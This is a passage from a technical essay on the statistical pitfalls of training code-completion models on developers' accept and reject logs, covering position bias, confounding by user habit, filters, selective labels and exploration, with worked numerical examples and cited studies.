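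The suggestions predicted least likely to be accepted support this too. When the researchers applied the predictor from their larger dataset to the laboratory sessions, two kinds stood out among those it scored lowest. One was a single punctuation mark, such as a closing bracket, which programmers may not have noticed. The other was the rest of a half-typed word, such as `agonal()` for someone typing `diagonal()`. These completions can be correct, but the programmer already knows the word and is in the middle of typing it.

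### The interface

The best data on how presentation affects acceptance come from a free VS Code plugin described in *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The plugin shows two completions from different models, one above the other. The user presses Tab to accept the top one, presses Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keeps typing to reject both. In three months, 1,642 users made 11,604 choices across ten models.

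The plugin waits until both completions are ready, so the slower model determines the delay. Users were less likely to accept either completion after a longer delay. To shorten it, the researchers paired fast models more often, which cut the median delay from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. However, they did not vary the delay at random. Slow completions came from different models than fast ones, and perhaps in longer files, so the delay may not fully explain the lower acceptance.

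In another of their results, users who accepted one of the two completions shown tended to choose the one from the faster model, after adjusting for the models' overall strength and the length of the text. Waiting cannot explain this, because both completions appeared at the same moment. The effect was small and its 95% interval reached zero, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, completions from slower and faster models differ in some other way that users notice, and speed is confounded with that difference.

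The longer average generation times that Jiang and colleagues found among accepted suggestions may reflect more than differences between developers. A slow suggestion may reach the screen only if the user has stopped typing, and people who are waiting accept more. A log of displayed suggestions could then make delay look harmless or even helpful, although many slow suggestions never got a response.

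The order of display has a much clearer effect. The plugin ordered the completions at random, so the top one was no better on average, and users would have chosen it half the time if the layout had no effect. They chose it 86% of the time. The layout therefore caused the difference, though this could be due to the position, the simpler keypress or both.

Chi and colleagues doubt that users were pressing Tab automatically, because users took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top completion. Those who chose the bottom one took 9 seconds, and took longer when the two completions were more similar, as one would expect if they were comparing them. Similarity made no such difference for those who chose the top one, who may have read only that completion and accepted it because it was good enough.

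A rough calculation shows how much information is lost to this position bias. Suppose some users always take the top completion and the rest choose on merit, which leads them to the top one half the time. For the top completion to get 86% of all choices, 72% of choices must come from users who always take it, and those choices don't show which completion was better. Random order stops the bias from favouring any model, but if an editor always put its most confident suggestion on top, the extra accepts would seem to confirm that its confidence was justified.

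*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models predict developers' preferences. It deals with the problem by keeping only the plugin's records in which the user chose the second completion, because someone who passes over the first has more likely looked at both. This discards about six in seven choices. The remaining cases are also unusual, because they come from more patient users or from moments when the first completion was clearly bad.

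Using a language model as the judge does not remove position effects. Mittal and colleagues showed the judges each pair in both orders, and many verdicts changed with the order. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, agreed with the developer on 68% of the code completions for which its verdict stayed the same, but on only 56% of all completions.

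## When habit and context bias the update

Suppose a code editor can write completions in two styles, A and B. Some developers in its log are habitual accepters, who press Tab readily, and the rest are sceptics, who rarely do.

| | Displays of A | Accepts of A | Displays of B | Accepts of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual accepters | 800 | 480 (60%) | 200 | 140 (70%) |
| Sceptics | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 120 (15%) |
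| Everyone | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 1,000 | 260 (26%) |

Both groups prefer B, yet A looks almost twice as good in the bottom row because the editor showed A mostly to the group that accepts often. The gap between the groups is large but plausible, given how widely accept rates varied among the programmers Mozannar and colleagues observed.

Now suppose the training code treats this log as the output of a single policy that chose each style half the time. Each accept of B adds 0.5 to the gradient towards B and each accept of A subtracts 0.5, so the gradient is (260 − 500) × 0.5 / 2,000 = −0.06 per display. If both groups had seen both styles equally often, the accept rates would have been 35% for A and 42.5% for B. The gradient would then have been +0.019, so the actual update is about three times too large and in the wrong direction.

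### Confounding, noise and differences in taste

Each display has two potential outcomes: whether the developer would accept A if the editor showed A, and whether they would accept B if it showed B. Only one of these happens, because the editor shows only one style. There is no confounding if, within a given context, both potential outcomes are statistically independent of the style the editor showed. In the table they are not independent. If the editor had shown B to the people who saw A, 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 15% = 59% of them would have accepted it, whereas 26% of the people who did see B accepted it.

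Roughly, a confounder is something that influences both which suggestion the editor shows and whether the user accepts it. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) compares six candidate definitions and settles on a stricter one, in which a confounder must precede the editor's choice of suggestion and belong to a minimal set of variables that removes the confounding when the analysis holds them fixed. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. In the table, the developer's group is such a set by itself.

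People also use "bias" for factors that only add noise. A developer in a good mood may be 20 percentage points more likely to accept any suggestion. If the editor doesn't choose suggestions according to mood, this makes each decision less informative but doesn't favour one style of suggestion over another.

Other factors change which style the objective rewards. If experienced developers prefer code without comments and beginners prefer code with them, the style that earns more reward depends on how many of each group are in the data, even if the editor picks the style at random. Statisticians call a factor like experience an effect modifier.

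*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts who use a chatbot. They ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. When users write their own prompts, expertise is a confounder because it affects both the answers they see and the answers they prefer. Assigning prompts at random removes this confounding, although experts and other users still have different preferences.

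Habit can have several of these effects at once. In the table, habitual accepters are 50 points more likely than sceptics to accept A and 55 points more likely to accept B. The 50 points common to both styles are harmless noise if the editor chooses between the styles at random, and a source of confounding if it doesn't. The extra 5 points for B are a difference in taste.

An odds ratio, which is what logistic regression estimates, can change when the data are split by user even if there is no confounding, so such a change is not a reliable test for confounding. Suppose both groups see both styles equally often, so there is no confounding. The odds of acceptance (accepts divided by rejects) are then 1.56 times as high for B as for A among habitual accepters and 1.59 times as high among sceptics, but only 1.37 times as high in the pooled data. Differences in accept rates don't have this problem.

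### Why random sampling removes the bias

On-policy training seems to avoid confounding altogether, because the policy draws each suggestion *a* with a probability π(*a* | *x*) that depends only on the context *x*. Two developers with identical contexts have the same chance of seeing style A, however readily they press Tab.

To prove that habit then cancels, let *u* stand for everything about the user that is not in the context. Suppose the user's habit adds an amount *h*(*x*, *u*) to the expected reward, whatever the suggestion. The habit's contribution to the policy gradient is

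(1) average over *x*, *u* and *a* of *h*(*x*, *u*) · ∇log π(*a* | *x*)

(2) = average over *x* and *u* of *h*(*x*, *u*) · Σₐ π(*a* | *x*) · ∇log π(*a* | *x*)

(3) = average over *x* and *u* of *h*(*x*, *u*) · Σₐ ∇π(*a* | *x*)

(4) = 0

Line 2 holds only if the suggestion is independent of *u* given the context. Otherwise the probability of *a* would depend on *u*, and π(*a* | *x*) would be the wrong weight. Line 3 uses the chain rule. Line 4 holds because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0.

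The effect of habit cancels out even if the policy shows one style more often than the other. Suppose it shows B 20% of the time and A the rest, and habit raises every suggestion's chance of acceptance by 50 percentage points. In 1,000 displays, habit produces 100 extra accepts of B, each adding 0.8 to the gradient, and 400 extra accepts of A, each subtracting 0.2, for a net effect of 80 − 80 = 0. The more common style gets more habitual accepts, but each one changes the gradient less.

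Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, use the same algebra for a different purpose. In their examples, outside events such as bursts of network traffic affect the reward, and the policy cannot observe them in advance. They prove that subtracting a quantity based on those events leaves the average gradient unchanged, as long as the events are independent of the action given the policy's observation.

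If habit affects some suggestions more than others, it no longer cancels completely. Random sampling still prevents confounding, because each suggestion's average reward comes from the same mix of users. The gradient is therefore correct for the average user response in that context, although that average still reflects differences in users' tastes.

### Where the argument fails

The choice has to still be random when it reaches the training data. Many editors put a filter between the model and the screen, and this filter may depend on the user's past decisions. Copilot's did in 2022, and the one Jiang and colleagues propose would too.

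Suppose the policy draws each style 500 times for each group, and a filter hides suggestions with less than a 12% chance of acceptance. Sceptics then never see A. With rewards of 0.75 for an accept, −0.25 for a reject and 0 for a hidden suggestion, the totals are:

| | Total for A | Total for B | The update favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 175 | B |
| Filter, with hidden suggestions kept in the data | 175 | 175 | Neither |
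| Filter, with hidden suggestions discarded and the average reward subtracted | 58 | −58 | A |

The middle row is correct for the policy and filter as a combined system, since A does no harm when the filter catches it. But the policy no longer learns that sceptics dislike A, and it would perform badly if someone removed the filter. The last row is wrong because subtracting an average reward is harmless only if the data contains the styles in the proportions in which the policy drew them.

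**Rollout.** Two checkpoints could easily produce the opening table. Suppose checkpoint 41 writes style A 80% of the time and runs on the habitual accepters' machines, while checkpoint 42 writes style B 80% of the time and runs on the sceptics'. Each checkpoint samples at random, and its own records correctly show that B is better. The error comes from pooling the records without accounting for which checkpoint produced them. A similar effect could partly explain Jiang and colleagues' finding that accepts came from older editor versions, if the tool's keenest users were slow to update.

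Training on one checkpoint at a time avoids the false comparison, but the update reflects only the people who used that checkpoint. For example, a checkpoint that is live only on a Saturday learns only from people who program that day.

Engineers may remove sessions without a single accept because they assume the user wasn't paying attention. A sceptic who rejects ten suggestions then contributes no reward instead of −2.5, while rejections from a user who accepted something else stay in the data. As a result, the policy learns to interrupt more.

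Restricting the data to active users can even create a bias where there was none. Suppose a company assigns users at random to an old or a new checkpoint, and on both, habitual accepters take 60% of suggestions and sceptics take 10%. The old checkpoint annoys the sceptics so much that they switch it off. If the two groups are equal in size and use, the accept rate among users who are still active is 60% for the old checkpoint and 35% for the new one. Holding activity fixed causes this error, because whether users stay active depends partly on the checkpoint. Activity can look like a confounder because it is associated with both the checkpoint and acceptance, but a confounder has to precede the choice of checkpoint.

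Random sampling by today's policy doesn't help if the reward comes from an outcome predictor trained on old logs. A predictor trained on the opening table without the user's group as an input would give A a 50% chance of acceptance and B 26%, and any policy trained on those scores would move towards A.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested predictors on such data, using a public set of paired chatbot answers in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In the original data, each group saw only prompts of the matching kind. An earlier team had added artificial labels for the missing combinations, so the two researchers could vary how often prompts matched the labeller's objective. When every training prompt matched, all three of their reward models scored just under 55% on mismatched prompts, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy improved as the training data included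 more mismatched examples. Penalizing the model for encoding which objective a prompt belonged to also helped. But the researchers gave every model the labeller's objective, which an editor's log doesn't contain.

Meta's predictor of heart reactions seems to have had a similar problem. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, when farewells are also more likely, and Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. A policy trained on the predictor's scores began saying goodbye to users before they had finished.

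**Earlier suggestions.** A bad suggestion can make a developer less trusting and so less likely to accept the next one. The model still draws the next suggestion at random given the context, so the developer's mood doesn't confound the effect of that suggestion. But the immediate reward for a bad suggestion leaves out the harm it does to later ones. Suppose an intrusive suggestion has a 30% chance of acceptance and a restrained one 25%, but the intrusive one lowers the chance for each of the next ten suggestions by one percentage point. With a reward of 1 per accept, the intrusive suggestion's expected immediate reward is 0.05 higher, but its full effect is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05.

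Real confounding can return if one draw produces several suggestions, as with the Copilot model that returns a batch of edits. The first edit affects the user's mood, but the second comes from the same draw, so it isn't sampled independently in the new context. When colleagues share code, a suggestion that one accepts can also change what another sees. This can violate the assumption, in the usual definition of confounding, that one person's outcome doesn't depend on what others were shown.

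### Silence and frequent users

Habit cancels between suggestions, but it doesn't cancel between making a suggestion and staying silent. In the simplified reward that Jain describes, silence always earns 0, so habit adds to the reward only when the editor shows something. The sum in line 3 of the proof then leaves out silence, and what remains is

average over *x* and *u* of *h*(*x*, *u*) · ∇(1 − π(silence | *x*))

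The bracket is the probability of showing a suggestion. Users who accept readily push it up, and sceptics push it down.

With a 25% threshold, showing B is worth 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 for a habitual accepter and 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10 for a sceptic. If a fifth of the people in some context are accepters and the rest are sceptics, the average value is 0.2 × 0.45 − 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.01. Without a way to distinguish the two groups, the best policy is therefore to show B to everyone, although four in five would be better off without it.

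Whether this counts as bias depends on why people accept. If habitual accepters really benefit that much, the policy is maximizing the average benefit but making sceptics worse off. If they press Tab without thinking, the reward overstates the benefit. Adding the user's recent accept rate to the context would let the policy withhold suggestions from sceptics, but it wouldn't show whether the accepters' decisions were good.

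The policy gradient also averages over suggestions, so frequent users have more influence on the update. Suppose one developer sees 1,800 suggestions a week and nine others see 100 each. The frequent user accepts bare code 50% of the time and commented code 30%, while the others accept bare code 30% of the time and commented code 40%. Bare code then has the higher acceptance rate across all suggestions, 43% to 33%, even though commented code has the higher rate, 39% to 32%, when each developer is weighted equally.

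Dividing each record's weight by its user's number of suggestions gives every user the same total weight. It also adds noise, because a record from an occasional user now counts 18 times as much as one from the frequent user. If single outcomes are equally noisy for everyone, the 2,700 records are then as informative as about 1,100 equally weighted ones. Whether to weight users equally also depends on whom the product should serve, which no statistical method can settle. Evaluation involves the same choice. Han and colleagues assigned users to chatbots at random but calculated hearts per message, so talkative users had more influence on the result.

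### Baselines and comparisons within a user

A baseline is an expected reward that the training code subtracts from the observed one. An acceptance is less informative from a user who accepts 65% of suggestions than from one who accepts 12.5%, and a per-user baseline accounts for this. By the cancellation proof, the baseline doesn't change the average gradient as long as it doesn't depend on the suggestion. The policy doesn't need the user's identity as an input.

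Suppose the two groups from the opening table see both styles equally often. The number of records needed to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the gradient is then:

| Baseline | Records needed |
|---|---|
| None | 27,500 |
| Same for everyone (38.75%) | 16,800 |
| Separate for each group (65% and 12.5%) | 11,900 |

The benefit can be much larger when outside events dominate the reward. In Mao and colleagues' example of assigning computing jobs to two servers, a baseline that used the actual sequence of arriving jobs cut the variance of the gradient by a factor of 50, and the resulting policy earned a 33% higher reward. They could learn such baselines efficiently by replaying the same arrivals many times, but no one can replay the events that influence a developer's decisions to accept or reject suggestions.

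A user's baseline should come from records before the current suggestion. An average of all the user's records includes the outcome being compared with it. If the user has *n* independent records, this multiplies their contribution to the gradient by 1 − 1/*n*. A user with ten records loses a tenth of their influence, and a user with one record loses all of it.

Baselines don't solve the problem with silence. Subtracting the same number from the rewards for showing a suggestion and for staying silent leaves the preference between them unchanged. Subtracting a user's average only from the rewards for shown suggestions would make the average suggestion worth zero for every user, so the 25% threshold would no longer apply.

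Many users have too few records for a reliable baseline of their own, so it makes sense to group similar users. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) at Apple do this in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*. They subtract the average past reward of the user's preference group from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. This normalization needs only past rewards, so it could also work in an editor, where each suggestion gets one response.

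In a test on film choices, a Qwen model trained this way picked the right film 75.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for ordinary GRPO. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank slightly, from 12.5 to 11.3 points. Assigning people to groups at random removed the benefit, and very small groups had too little data. The method assumes people's preferences stay the same. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) likewise compares each user's rewards with those of similar users, and adds a reference point specific to that user.

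Unlike subtracting a baseline, dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective, though the change may be desirable. In the opening example, the standard deviation of a single outcome is about 0.48 for habitual accepters and 0.33 for sceptics, so dividing by it would make sceptics' preferences count 44% more than before, relative to accepters'.

A more direct remedy is to compare styles within the same user. Habitual accepters prefer B by 10 points and sceptics by 5, and averaging these differences gives the correct answer of 7.5 points even from the confounded table. This removes only the bias from stable traits, so the result is still confounded if a developer sees A on relaxed days and B before deadlines. Someone who accepts everything, or nothing, provides no information about which style is better.

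### Assigning checkpoints at random

Randomly assigning users to checkpoints that run at the same time balances habits and projects across the checkpoints on average. The pattern in the two-checkpoint version of the opening table could then arise only by chance. If each new checkpoint normally replaces the last, this means keeping a random share of users on the old one for a while.

Random assignment doesn't keep the groups balanced if people leave because of what they were shown. It also doesn't correct for filters that depend on the user or for suggestions that spread between colleagues. It balances the users who are online during the comparison, so two checkpoints compared only at night may rank differently during the day.

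### Action-centred bandits

Another way to handle habit, used in mobile health, is to model it separately from the effect of an app's suggestions. HeartSteps is a phone app that sends people suggestions to walk up to five times a day. How much someone walks depends mostly on their routine, the weather and many things the app cannot measure. In *Action Centered Contextual Bandits*, Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues (2017) therefore split the reward into the steps the person would take without a suggestion, which may change in any way over time, and the suggestion's effect, which they assume follows a simple, stable formula.

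Their method estimates the effect without modelling the rest. If the app sends a message with probability π, it multiplies the observed reward by 1 − π after sending one and by −π after staying silent. The average result is

π(1 − π) × (reward with the message − reward without it)

Suppose the app sends a message 60% of the time, and someone takes 1,000 steps with a message and 900 without. The average is 0.24 × (1,000 − 900) = 24. On a day when the person takes 5,000 extra steps with or without a message, the average is 0.24 × (6,000 − 5,900), which is also 24.

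The multipliers 1 − π and −π are the gradients of the log-probability for a policy with two options and one weight, so the policy gradient already has this protection against habit. Greenewald and colleagues add an estimate of the effect itself and a guarantee about how much reward the method can lose while learning.

They tested the method on about 34,000 recorded decisions from HeartSteps, without running a trial with new users. They estimated that it would raise step counts by 3.9% over the study's original random messages, compared with 1.6% for a standard bandit algorithm.

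The protection depends on keeping the choice random. If an editor always shows style A in the morning and style B in the afternoon, nobody can separate the effect of the style from the effect of the time of day. *Semiparametric Contextual Bandits* (Krishnamurthy, Wu and Syrgkanis, 2018) proves that any algorithm whose choices are fully determined by past data can fail badly when the background reward changes. Greenewald and colleagues kept the chance of sending a message between 20% and 80%, partly because users may stop paying attention to messages that arrive too regularly.

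The probability limits also have a drawback, since the app must sometimes send a message when sending nothing would be better. Kim and Paik (2019), in *Contextual Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm for Semiparametric Reward Model*, point out that Greenewald and colleagues' bound on losses grows with 1 / (minimum probability × (1 − maximum probability)). That factor is 25 for limits of 20% and 80%, and it becomes infinite without limits. Kim and Paik's method doesn't need the limits. They tested it on Yahoo's news recommendations, where the changing background is a visitor's general tendency to click on anything, much like a developer's tendency to press Tab.

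The assumption of a simple, stable effect is also doubtful. *RoME* (2023), a later study of mobile-health bandits, found that the effect of messages clearly varied between users and over time. Its model accounts for both kinds of variation.

Applying this to an editor would require a different reward. HeartSteps counts steps whether or not it sends a message, but an accept can happen only after a suggestion. The editor could instead withhold some suggestions at random and measure an outcome that doesn't depend on one being shown, such as how much code the developer writes in the next minute and later keeps. The developer's usual speed would then cancel out even when comparing showing a suggestion with showing none.

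Such a measure would be far noisier than an accept. Suppose a suggestion adds 5 characters a minute on average, the standard deviation is 100, and the editor withholds half of its suggestions. Measuring the effect to within a tenth of its size would take about 160,000 randomized occasions, which is practical for a product with Tab's traffic but not for a small one.

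## Suggestions that were never shown

A code editor can record whether a developer accepts a suggestion only if it shows the suggestion. When it shows nothing, the log contains no evidence about whether withholding the suggestion was right. This problem, called one-sided feedback, affects any system that withholds suggestions, whether the decision is made by a separate filter or by the policy itself.

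When a filter hides suggestions, its underestimates of their chance of acceptance are much harder to correct than its overestimates. Suppose a filter hides every suggestion whose estimated chance of acceptance is below 25%. In configuration files it estimates 40%, but the true chance is 10%. The editor shows these suggestions, developers reject most of them, and retraining lowers the estimate until the filter hides them. In test files the filter estimates 10%, because an early checkpoint wrote bad tests. A newer checkpoint writes tests that developers would accept 40% of the time, but the editor never shows them. The company therefore collects no data that could correct the estimate, which stays at 10% however often the company retrains the filter.

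Bad luck can have the same effect. Suppose the filter judges each kind of situation by its first ten suggestions and permanently hides suggestions in that situation if developers accept two or fewer. Even if developers would accept 40% in the long run, there is a 17% chance that the filter hides them.

### Apple tasting and selective labels

Computer scientists call this problem apple tasting, a name from *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992). A program accepts or rejects each item but, unlike in the usual model of online learning, receives the right answer only for items it accepts. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) explains that the name comes from a seller who can find out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it, but can't sell it afterward. Showing a suggestion corresponds to tasting an apple, except that the goal is to find a good suggestion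 rather than a bad apple.

Statisticians who study human decisions use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are observed only after some decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where the court doesn't learn whether a defendant would return for the hearing unless the judge releases them.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, study a lender who gains 1 − *c* from a repaid loan, loses *c* on a default and gets 0 for refusing. This is the threshold reward with *c* in place of τ. They prove that a lender who retrains a fixed cut-off rule on its own loans can get stuck with a worse rule than necessary. The applicants whom the old rule refused are missing from the data, so a new rule that keeps refusing them looks as profitable on that data as one that lends to the reliable ones. According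 to *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), the lender may have to make some random decisions to find the best rule, even if that rule involves no randomness.

Retraining can even make the mistake worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example, adapted here to an editor. Developers would accept every suggestion. Nine in ten suggestions are of type A and the rest are of type B. The filter has one weight, θ, which can range from 0 to 5. It predicts that developers will accept a type B suggestion with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) and a type A suggestion with probability 1 / (1 + e^θ). The editor shows suggestions with a predicted probability of at least 50%. If θ starts above 0, the editor shows only type B. Developers accept all of those, so retraining pushes θ up to 5, where the predicted probability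 for type A is 0.7%. Training on the outcomes of all suggestions would have set θ to 0, and the editor would have shown everything.

This filter is unrealistically crude, because raising one prediction automatically lowers the other. But large models also use the same weights in many situations, so what they learn from shown suggestions changes their predictions for hidden ones. To address this, Valdrighi and colleagues keep the hidden cases in the training data, give each a plausible range for its chance of a positive outcome, and train against the worst case in that range. In a lending experiment, this method did nearly as well as training with every outcome known.

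### The 2022 Copilot filter

The best-documented acceptance filter is the one that Parth Thakkar found in GitHub Copilot's code and described in *copilot internals*. It worked in four steps:

1. The extension applied some fixed rules. For example, it made no request if there was ordinary code to the right of the cursor.
2. It computed 11 features of the situation.
3. It multiplied each feature by a weight, added up the results and converted the sum into a score between 0 and 1. This is logistic regression.
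4. If the score was below 15%, it sent no request, so the model never generated a suggestion.

De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024), in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, list the weights. These are the main ones:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| User's response to the previous suggestion | 0.997 |
| Only whitespace after the cursor | 0.700 |
| Cursor's position, as a share of the file | 0.419 |
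| Time since the previous response (logarithm) | −0.174 |
| Length of the last line (logarithm) | −0.230 |
| Programming language | −0.654 to 0.358 |
| Last character before the cursor | −1.56 to 1.15 |

(Their name for the first feature is "previous filter label". Thakkar identifies it as whether the user accepted or rejected the previous suggestion, and GitHub (2023) confirmed that the filter used this information.)

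In logistic regression, a weight of 0.997 multiplies the odds by e^0.997 = 2.7. If the feature is 1 after an accept and 0 after a reject, a cursor position that scores 30% after an accept has odds of 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. After a reject, its odds are 0.43 / 2.7 = 0.16, a score of 13.7%, so Copilot shows no suggestion. A reject likewise suppresses the suggestion at every position that would have scored between 15% and 32% after an accept.

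One rejection can therefore stop Copilot from showing a suggestion at the next position. The developer then has nothing to accept, so the feature stays at 0. Waiting only lowers the score, because the weight on elapsed time is negative. To see another suggestion, the developer has to reach a more favourable position. Typing an opening round bracket, for example, adds 0.932 to the sum, which would raise the 13.7% to about 29%. If the developer accepts the suggestion that appears there, the feature returns to 1. Most logged rejections probably don't reflect a considered judgment, so a developer who typed past one suggestion without reading it could miss several others.

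GitHub reported that the filter cut unwanted suggestions by 4.5%. That figure doesn't account for any wanted suggestions the filter also removed. A later filter, described in GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding*, used more information about the developer's habits and raised the accept rate by a relative 6%. Cursor has since moved the decision about whether to show a suggestion into Tab's policy, while JetBrains was still testing separate filters in 2026.

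De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi also tried a Copilot-style filter on live users of their own completion plugin, after fitting new weights to the plugin's logs. The acceptance rate was 0.62% with the filter and 1.42% without one. Only 34 developers took part, so the difference may partly reflect who was coding when. Selective labels are also a plausible explanation. The plugin had previously made automatic suggestions only after certain characters, such as a full stop. Its logs covered other positions only when a developer had pressed a key to request a suggestion, and the researchers counted every such request as a success. A filter trained on these logs would learn to predict success at every other position, and in the live test the plugin made automatic suggestions there too.

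### Checking a filter against old logs

A company can test a new filter on records from a time when the editor showed more suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues did this with their Copilot logs. They tested the cautious setting that hides a quarter of suggestions and a stricter one that ignores the resources used to generate suggestions the editor then withholds. The stricter setting would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, 91.3% of which developers had rejected.

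The researchers calculated that the stricter setting would have raised the accept rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, though they expected this to be an overestimate. The figure is too high, partly because of an error in the formula. Of 1,000 suggestions, developers accepted 225. The filter hides 529, of which developers had accepted 8.7%, or 46. That leaves 225 − 46 = 179 accepts among 471 suggestions, which is 38%. The paper's formula instead removes 4.6% *of the accepts*, or about 10, leaving 215. The paper's other projection, a rise of 7.2 points for the cautious setting, matches the same formula, and the correct figure would be 5.8 points.

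The corrected count also shows what the filter costs. It hides 46 of the 225 suggestions that developers accepted, or one in five.

Even 38% assumes that developers would treat the remaining suggestions exactly as they did before, which is unlikely for several reasons:

- Developers who see half as many suggestions may read each one more carefully, or stop expecting them and type past them.
- If the editor hides a suggestion that the developer would have accepted, the file develops differently, and so do all later suggestions.
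- The filter's inputs include the developer's last five actions and the last five suggestions shown, and the filter changes both.

The last point can produce the same trap as in Copilot. Mozannar and colleagues describe a programmer who has rejected 30 suggestions in a row and will probably reject the next one too. While the filter hides suggestions, the programmer can't accept any, so that history can't improve. They recommend a keyboard shortcut that lets the user see a suggestion anyway.

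This kind of test also works only for a filter that hides more than the old editor did, because the old logs have no outcomes for suggestions that were never shown. Once the strict filter is live, its own logs will lack outcomes for hidden suggestions like the 529, so nobody can repeat the calculation to see whether the 8.7% has risen.

### Showing some suggestions anyway

The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes showing suggestions that the system predicts the user will reject, to check the prediction. In the simplest version, the editor shows each suggestion below the cut-off with a probability of 0.02 and logs that probability. Later calculations can then count each suggestion shown this way as fifty, so that the sample represents all the suggestions below the cut-off.

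Suppose the test-file situation from the beginning comes up 10,000 times a day. The editor shows 200 of these suggestions and developers accept about 80. The estimated acceptance rate is now 40%, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the mistake is obvious after one day.

With the timings used earlier to derive the 25% threshold, a suggestion with a 10% chance of acceptance wastes 1.2 seconds on average, and one with a 40% chance saves 1.2 seconds. If the filter was right about the test files, exploring wastes 4 minutes a day across all users, but if it was wrong, correcting it saves them 200 minutes a day. This comparison leaves out annoyance and lost trust, and it is much less favorable for rare situations. A situation that comes up 100 times a day yields only two exploratory displays, so reaching the same precision takes 100 days, and by then the company will have replaced the checkpoint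 many times.

Engineers using a filter like Copilot's would need to leave exploratory suggestions out of the feature that records whether the user accepted the previous suggestion. Users are likely to reject an exploratory suggestion, and that rejection would otherwise lower the score of the next suggestion.

Random exploration goes back to the original work on apple tasting, in which one of Helmbold and colleagues' algorithms tastes a random sample of the apples it would otherwise skip. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) applied the idea to deciding when a program should ask an expert for help, and had to raise the rate of exploration when some actions were much more common than others.

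Exploration can also be more selective and focus on uncertain estimates. An estimate of 10% needs much more checking if it is based on ten displays than if it is based on 10,000. One of the two methods in *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* measures how uncertain each prediction is and takes that into account when deciding whether to accept.

Exploration does not always have to be random. Chase and Mehalel (2024) proved in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that if any method can learn a set of rules from this kind of feedback, a method without randomness can too. Their result covers cases where one of the candidate rules fits every answer perfectly, but developers' decisions are far too noisy for that. Random displays also have the advantage of a known probability.

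### When the policy learns to be silent

When the policy itself can choose to show nothing, as in Cursor's Tab, it explores without a separate mechanism because it samples its choices at random. This works as long as the probability of showing a suggestion stays reasonably high. But training lowers that probability wherever showing nothing seems better, which leaves fewer accept and reject decisions to learn from in those situations.

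Suppose developers would accept a suggestion 40% of the time and the threshold for showing it is 25%, so showing it has an expected reward of 0.15. If the policy shows it with probability *s*, and a single weight controls whether to show it, the gradient with respect to that weight is *s*(1 − *s*) × 0.15. The policy must show the suggestion about 43 times before the average reward is two standard errors above zero.

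| Chance of showing | Displays per 10,000 opportunities | Gradient | Opportunities needed for 43 displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.0375 | 86 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.0135 | 430 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.0015 | 4,300 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.00015 | 43,000 |

The reward for showing nothing is 0 whether or not the developer wanted help, so those records don't show whether a suggestion would have been welcome. A policy that has nearly stopped making a certain kind of suggestion therefore takes hundreds of times longer than one that makes it often to learn that developers would now welcome it. If the probability of making the suggestion falls to exactly zero, even reweighting the log can't recover the missing outcomes.

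Cursor's new Tab model makes fewer suggestions, and we can't tell from its higher accept rate how many of the suggestions it withheld were ones developers would have wanted. Jain doesn't mention a minimum probability of showing a suggestion. The HeartSteps researchers set a minimum of 20% for their walking messages, and an editor could use a much lower one.

An editor can gather some evidence about whether it should have stayed silent without interrupting the developer. A developer who presses a key to request a suggestion has shown that silence was wrong at that moment, which is why de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi counted such requests as successes even if the developer then rejected the result. The editor can also generate a suggestion, withhold it, and compare it with what the developer types. This comparison misses suggestions that the developer would have accepted but wrote differently,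 or would never have thought of. Copilot's 2022 extension already collected suitable data for suggestions it did show. Thirty seconds after the developer accepted or rejected one, it captured the code at that point, and Thakkar suspects that GitHub used these snapshots for training.

### Users whose decisions stay out of training

Users respond to some suggestions that the company isn't allowed to train on. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained on interaction data from individual Copilot plans unless the user opts out. This data includes prompts, the code around the cursor, and suggestions that the user accepted or modified, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*. Business and Enterprise customers, students, and teachers are exempt. GitHub was already training on data from Microsoft's employees and credited it with higher acceptance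 rates in several programming languages, according to Thubron's *GitHub Copilot will use your data for AI training by default*. The opt-out default still applied in November 2026, and Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* lists the Max plan among those it covers. Jain's account of Tab doesn't specify which Cursor users' decisions are used for training.

The excluded users may well respond differently from everyone else, so this selection could do harm. Companies have private libraries and house styles, students write exercises, and people who opt out may be working on sensitive code.

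Suppose the excluded users see 60% of all suggestions:

| | Accept style A | Accept style B |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the training data (40% of suggestions) | 40% | 30% |
| Excluded users (60% of suggestions) | 20% | 35% |
| Everyone | 28% | 33% |

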